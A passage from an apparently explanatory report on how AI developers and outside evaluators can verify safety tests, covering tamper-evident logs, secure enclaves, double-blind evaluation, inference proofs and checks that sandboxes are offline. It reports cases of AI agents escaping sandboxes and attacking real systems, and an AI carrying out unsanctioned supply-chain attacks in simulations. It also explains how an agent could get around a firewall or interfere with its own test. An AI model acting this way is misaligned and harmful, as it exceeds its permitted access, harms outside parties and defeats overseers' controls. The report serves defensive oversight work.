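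A monitor shared by several AI evaluators could pass on warnings from one set of tests to another, which could give it an advantage over both developers and individual evaluators. The 2024 draft similarly suggests that when an unexpected safety problem appears in one trial, committees for closely related trials may consider sharing confidential results. In July, a shared monitor might have told AISI what Mythos 5 had done in Anthropic's tests before AISI started running the same model.

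Finding people for the job would be hard. The FDA says committee members should have no significant financial ties to the sponsor beyond their pay for serving, but also warns that defining independence too strictly can exclude the most knowledgeable people. AI evaluation has far fewer experts to choose from, and many already test models for the same developers.

### What is already in use

Tamper-evident logs are established outside AI testing. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps browsers detect fraudulent website certificates, covers billions of certificates. Clinical monitoring committees and shared nuclear equipment are also in use.

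For AI agents, most of the work is still proposals and prototypes. *Right to History* proposes a tree log of agents' actions on a computer. NovaFabric seals the record of a whole session and adds a time stamp from a trusted outside service. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Agent Flight Recorder mainly on artificial workloads, plus five real coding sessions with only 38 events in total. None of these projects is a trial between an AI developer and an outside evaluator.

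Agent Flight Recorder also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because developers may forbid users to log it. That would be a serious omission in a safety test. If the evaluator isn't allowed to see the reasoning, the developer could at least send a fingerprint of it with each response, so that any later change to the text could be detected.

The closest thing to a real trial is a pilot that the privacy organisation OpenMined ran with AISI and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that special hardware kept AISI's biology questions hidden from Anthropic while the model answered them. The pilot shows that a developer can take part in a test without seeing the questions. It didn't involve an agent that could attack outside systems.

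Two proposals concern what evaluators disclose after a test, and neither would warn a developer during one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks evaluators that can't release everything to say whether they use cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of unpublished material. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts.

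*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. For example, in the practices it published in August, Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor network activity continuously but doesn't mention tamper-evident logs. An evaluator that follows these practices already has the data for a connection feed, and could use a short program to fingerprint the data and send it to the developer. Sealed transcripts and neutral monitors would take longer to set up, because the two sides would first have to agree on a third party and pay it to be available at night.

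## Proving what ran and under which settings

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed a record, but it can't show which program wrote the record or whether the firewall around the sandbox was using the rules both sides had agreed on. Attestation can supply that evidence. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The processor measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result. Someone elsewhere checks the signed measurement before sending the machine anything secret.

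### From a key in the chip to a checked report

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe how the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Neither the cloud company that owns the machine nor the customer who rents it can forge its signature.

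As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints in a report. The checker sends a random number beforehand, and the report must include it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, and only this enclave can read what the checker encrypts with it.

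A fingerprint is of little use unless the checker knows which software produces it. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the software and get an identical copy with the same fingerprint. If the report shows a different fingerprint for the operating system, for example, the checker knows it isn't the agreed one and sends nothing.

The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. Staff at the cloud company could not read the memory even if they removed it.

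This protects the two sides only if the agreed software is sound. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the report. An enclave therefore needs an operating system without remote login and applications that can send out little or nothing.

The checker also has to trust the chip maker, which controls the signing keys and writes firmware that outsiders can't inspect or rebuild. Researchers have found weaknesses in such hardware. The checker can refuse a chip whose firmware is older than an agreed version, but that protects only against weaknesses the chip maker has already fixed.

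### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

An enclave normally protects one customer from a cloud company. An outside test has two customers, and each wants protection from the other. Trask and colleagues solve this by making both approve whatever the enclave will run:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own test code.
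2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. This party can switch the machine off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side requests a signed report from the enclave and compares it with the values it expects.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side sends its real material to the enclave, encrypted, along with its code. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
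6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The blacked-out parts are the weak point because hidden code could copy the evaluator's questions and send them out. The enclave therefore lets hidden code call only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere, so the evaluator knows the hidden code can't leak its questions, even though it doesn't learn how the developer combines the functions.

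OpenMined's 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic was a trial run that used substitutes for the model and the test questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot protected neither organisation's real secrets.

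In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial that went further, because both sides had real secrets to protect. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model whose weights Google does not release. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

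The technical report doesn't give the model's scores, so the trial is evidence only about the procedure. The protection was also less complete than designed, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's engineers couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from open components in the time they had, so some of its code was neither inspected nor restricted to the list of permitted functions.

Google also had several roles that the design would ideally separate. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Google was both the cloud company and the developer that AVERI wanted to hide its questions from, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system's builds. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, but it had much better protection than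 a promise not to log, because Intel and NVIDIA made the protected hardware and Google couldn't simply look inside.

An evaluator could reduce that trust by running the enclave on its own premises. A government could then keep classified questions in an approved building and have the developer send its model there in encrypted form. The developer would have to rely on the chip to protect its model from people with physical access to the machine. The guarantee for NVIDIA's H100, the processor used in both pilots, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a guide by the consultancy noze. A developer might reasonably refuse to send its best model under those conditions.

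### What the protection costs

The cost depends mostly on whether the enclave can use a graphics processor. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tried Amazon's enclaves, which can't use one. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Speed and price are per token, the word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit.

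| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model without an enclave, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor, but the enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth. The enclave needed a larger machine, which doubled the price, and the rest of the difference came from running without a graphics processor. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of newer enclaves that include a graphics processor at less than 5%.

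The prototype also had to use a compressed model because the original did not fit into memory. Its enclave can sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original, but the two versions may behave differently. Compression partly explains the lower score on the knowledge test. An evaluator that tests a compressed model for dangerous abilities could miss some that the original has.

Large models raise the same problem because they don't fit on one graphics processor. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said that confidential testing still needed significant efficiency gains to be practical for frontier models. Google's trial used a single H100, and Trask and colleagues want to move on to clusters. The largest models would need many attested machines with encrypted connections between them.

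People's time may cost more than the computing. In the 2024 pilot, preparing and approving one small test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computing. Reviewing the code of a real hacking test would take far longer, but the two sides could approve the code once and reuse it for thousands of runs.

Hiding the questions this well also prevents the developer from seeing anything the model does. That hardly matters when the test is a list of questions, since the model can only write text. In a hacking test, it would be worse than zero data retention, because the developer's filters couldn't check anything either unless they ran inside the enclave. The two sides could include a monitor in the code they approve and have the enclave alert them both when a command goes outside the permitted range. If the developer rented the machine, it could also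 switch the machine off. None of the pilots tried this, and none involved an agent that could attack anything.

### Which model gave the answer

Some evaluators don't mind the developer seeing their questions but want to know that the answers came from the right model. A developer could, in theory, send a test to a more cautious version than the one it sells. More innocently, it might update the model after the test, so the evaluator's report would describe a version no longer in use.

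An enclave can show which model ran by measuring its weights. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, a customer gets a signed statement that the model answering is the one that passed the audit. Cryptographers have also worked on proving this mathematically, which doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

Such a proof is useful only if checking it is much easier than running the model again. A well-known shortcut for multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, shows how that can be possible. Suppose someone claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

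A(B*r*) = C*r*

This takes about three million. If even one number in C is wrong, a list drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly reveal the error. Proofs for language models use more complex mathematics and also hide the weights, but they also rely on random checks that a false result is very unlikely to pass.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that those weights generated it. FlashProve doesn't keep an evaluator's questions secret from the developer, who has the prompt throughout.

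Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 GPU can then prove about 110 tokens per second, and checking a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs used between 72 and 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

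As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs of this type as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Anthropic's team also proved key properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean proofs don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

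FlashProve can't yet cover a hacking run. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and an agent's prompts grow far beyond that as results accumulate. Even if each of the 1,881 actions in the longest of Anthropic's disclosed runs had taken one request within that limit, the proofs would have filled about 35 gigabytes and taken nearly nine hours to check. An evaluator could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen requests, provided the developer had to commit to the model first and couldn't predict which requests it would have to prove. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system yet.

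The right weights can also behave differently under different settings. A developer might add a hidden instruction to every prompt or give the model less time to reason. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that cover these settings too, and uses spot-checks to avoid proving every layer again. *TOPLOC* requires less computation. It fingerprints the values a model calculates on the way to its answer, and in its experiments it caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. But the checker has to recalculate those values, which an evaluator can't do without a copy of the model.

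Enclaves can cover settings more simply by including them in what the chip measures. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a list of approved versions of its model, supporting software and standing instructions. A developer could add its cyber safeguards to such a list so an evaluator would know whether they were on.

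None of this would have made much difference to the incidents of 2026. Nobody disputed which model had acted, and in most of them the problem was the sandbox.

### Could anyone have proved that the sandbox was offline?

Anthropic and Irregular assumed that the test machines were offline. They could have used attestation to confirm before each run that a particular machine had started with particular firewall rules. That alone wouldn't have proved that the machine had no route to the internet, because a route can also run through equipment that the chip doesn't measure.

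| Part of the setup | What a signed report could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The machine the agent works on | Its software and network settings at the start | Changes the agent makes later |
| The firewall around the sandbox | The rules it loaded | Traffic that takes another path |
| A shared service, such as a package store | Its version and settings | Unknown flaws in that version |
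| Cloud network settings, routers and cables | Nothing, unless each device can sign a report of its own | A second connection, or a setting that someone changes during the run |

The firewall is the best place to start. If it ran in its own enclave, on a machine the agent couldn't reach, the enclave's report could include a fingerprint of the firewall's rules.

Routers are harder, but the evaluator could rely on them less by having every sandbox machine encrypt its traffic so that only the firewall could read it. If a router then sent a message to the wrong place, the recipient couldn't read it. The encryption would have to happen below the level at which the agent works, since a capable agent with full control of its machine could otherwise turn it off.

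Attestation shows only that a machine loaded the agreed settings, so the two sides would also need to choose the expected fingerprint carefully. If Irregular had calculated it from a written configuration with the isolation controls on, the open sandbox would have failed the check. If an engineer had instead copied it from the machine that was already running, the open sandbox would have passed every later check.

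A live connection test can cover some of what attestation leaves out. Before the run, a small program in the sandbox tries to contact a server the developer operates. It should try to connect by direct address, by name lookup and through any package store or other service the sandbox can reach. It could also look up the fictional target's name on the public internet. That lookup might have revealed the real company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked.

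If the developer's server receives no message, either the sandbox is closed or the program never ran. The evaluator can rule out the second by opening the connection on purpose, confirming that the message arrives, then closing the connection and trying again. Attestation also helps, because the chip can measure the test program and an enclave can sign the program's result together with a random number from the developer. The developer then knows that the agreed program ran on the agreed machine and that the result is new. Repeating the test every few minutes during the run would catch a route that opened later.

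The developer could make these checks a condition of access. Its API would refuse requests from a harness until the firewall's report matched and the connection test had failed to make an outside connection, so nobody would have to remember to look at the results.

This would probably have stopped the runs behind Anthropic's July disclosure, but it would have helped much less in the other cases. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so its machines would have passed any check against the intended settings. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws in the package store. A signed report would have confirmed that the store was running the approved version, which contained those flaws, and a connection test would have tried only the routes its designers had thought of.

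Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop a model that interferes with its own test. They suggest that if the model changed its harness or sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the chip measures the software as it loads, so something would have to measure it again during the run. A hacking sandbox is also supposed to change, because the agent installs tools and breaks into the target. The evaluator could repeatedly measure only the harness and firewall, which would catch an agent that rewrote the firewall's rules but not one that got around the firewall without changing them.

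Somebody still has to watch what the agent does, because a signed report on the sandbox would look the same whatever the agent did inside it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on.
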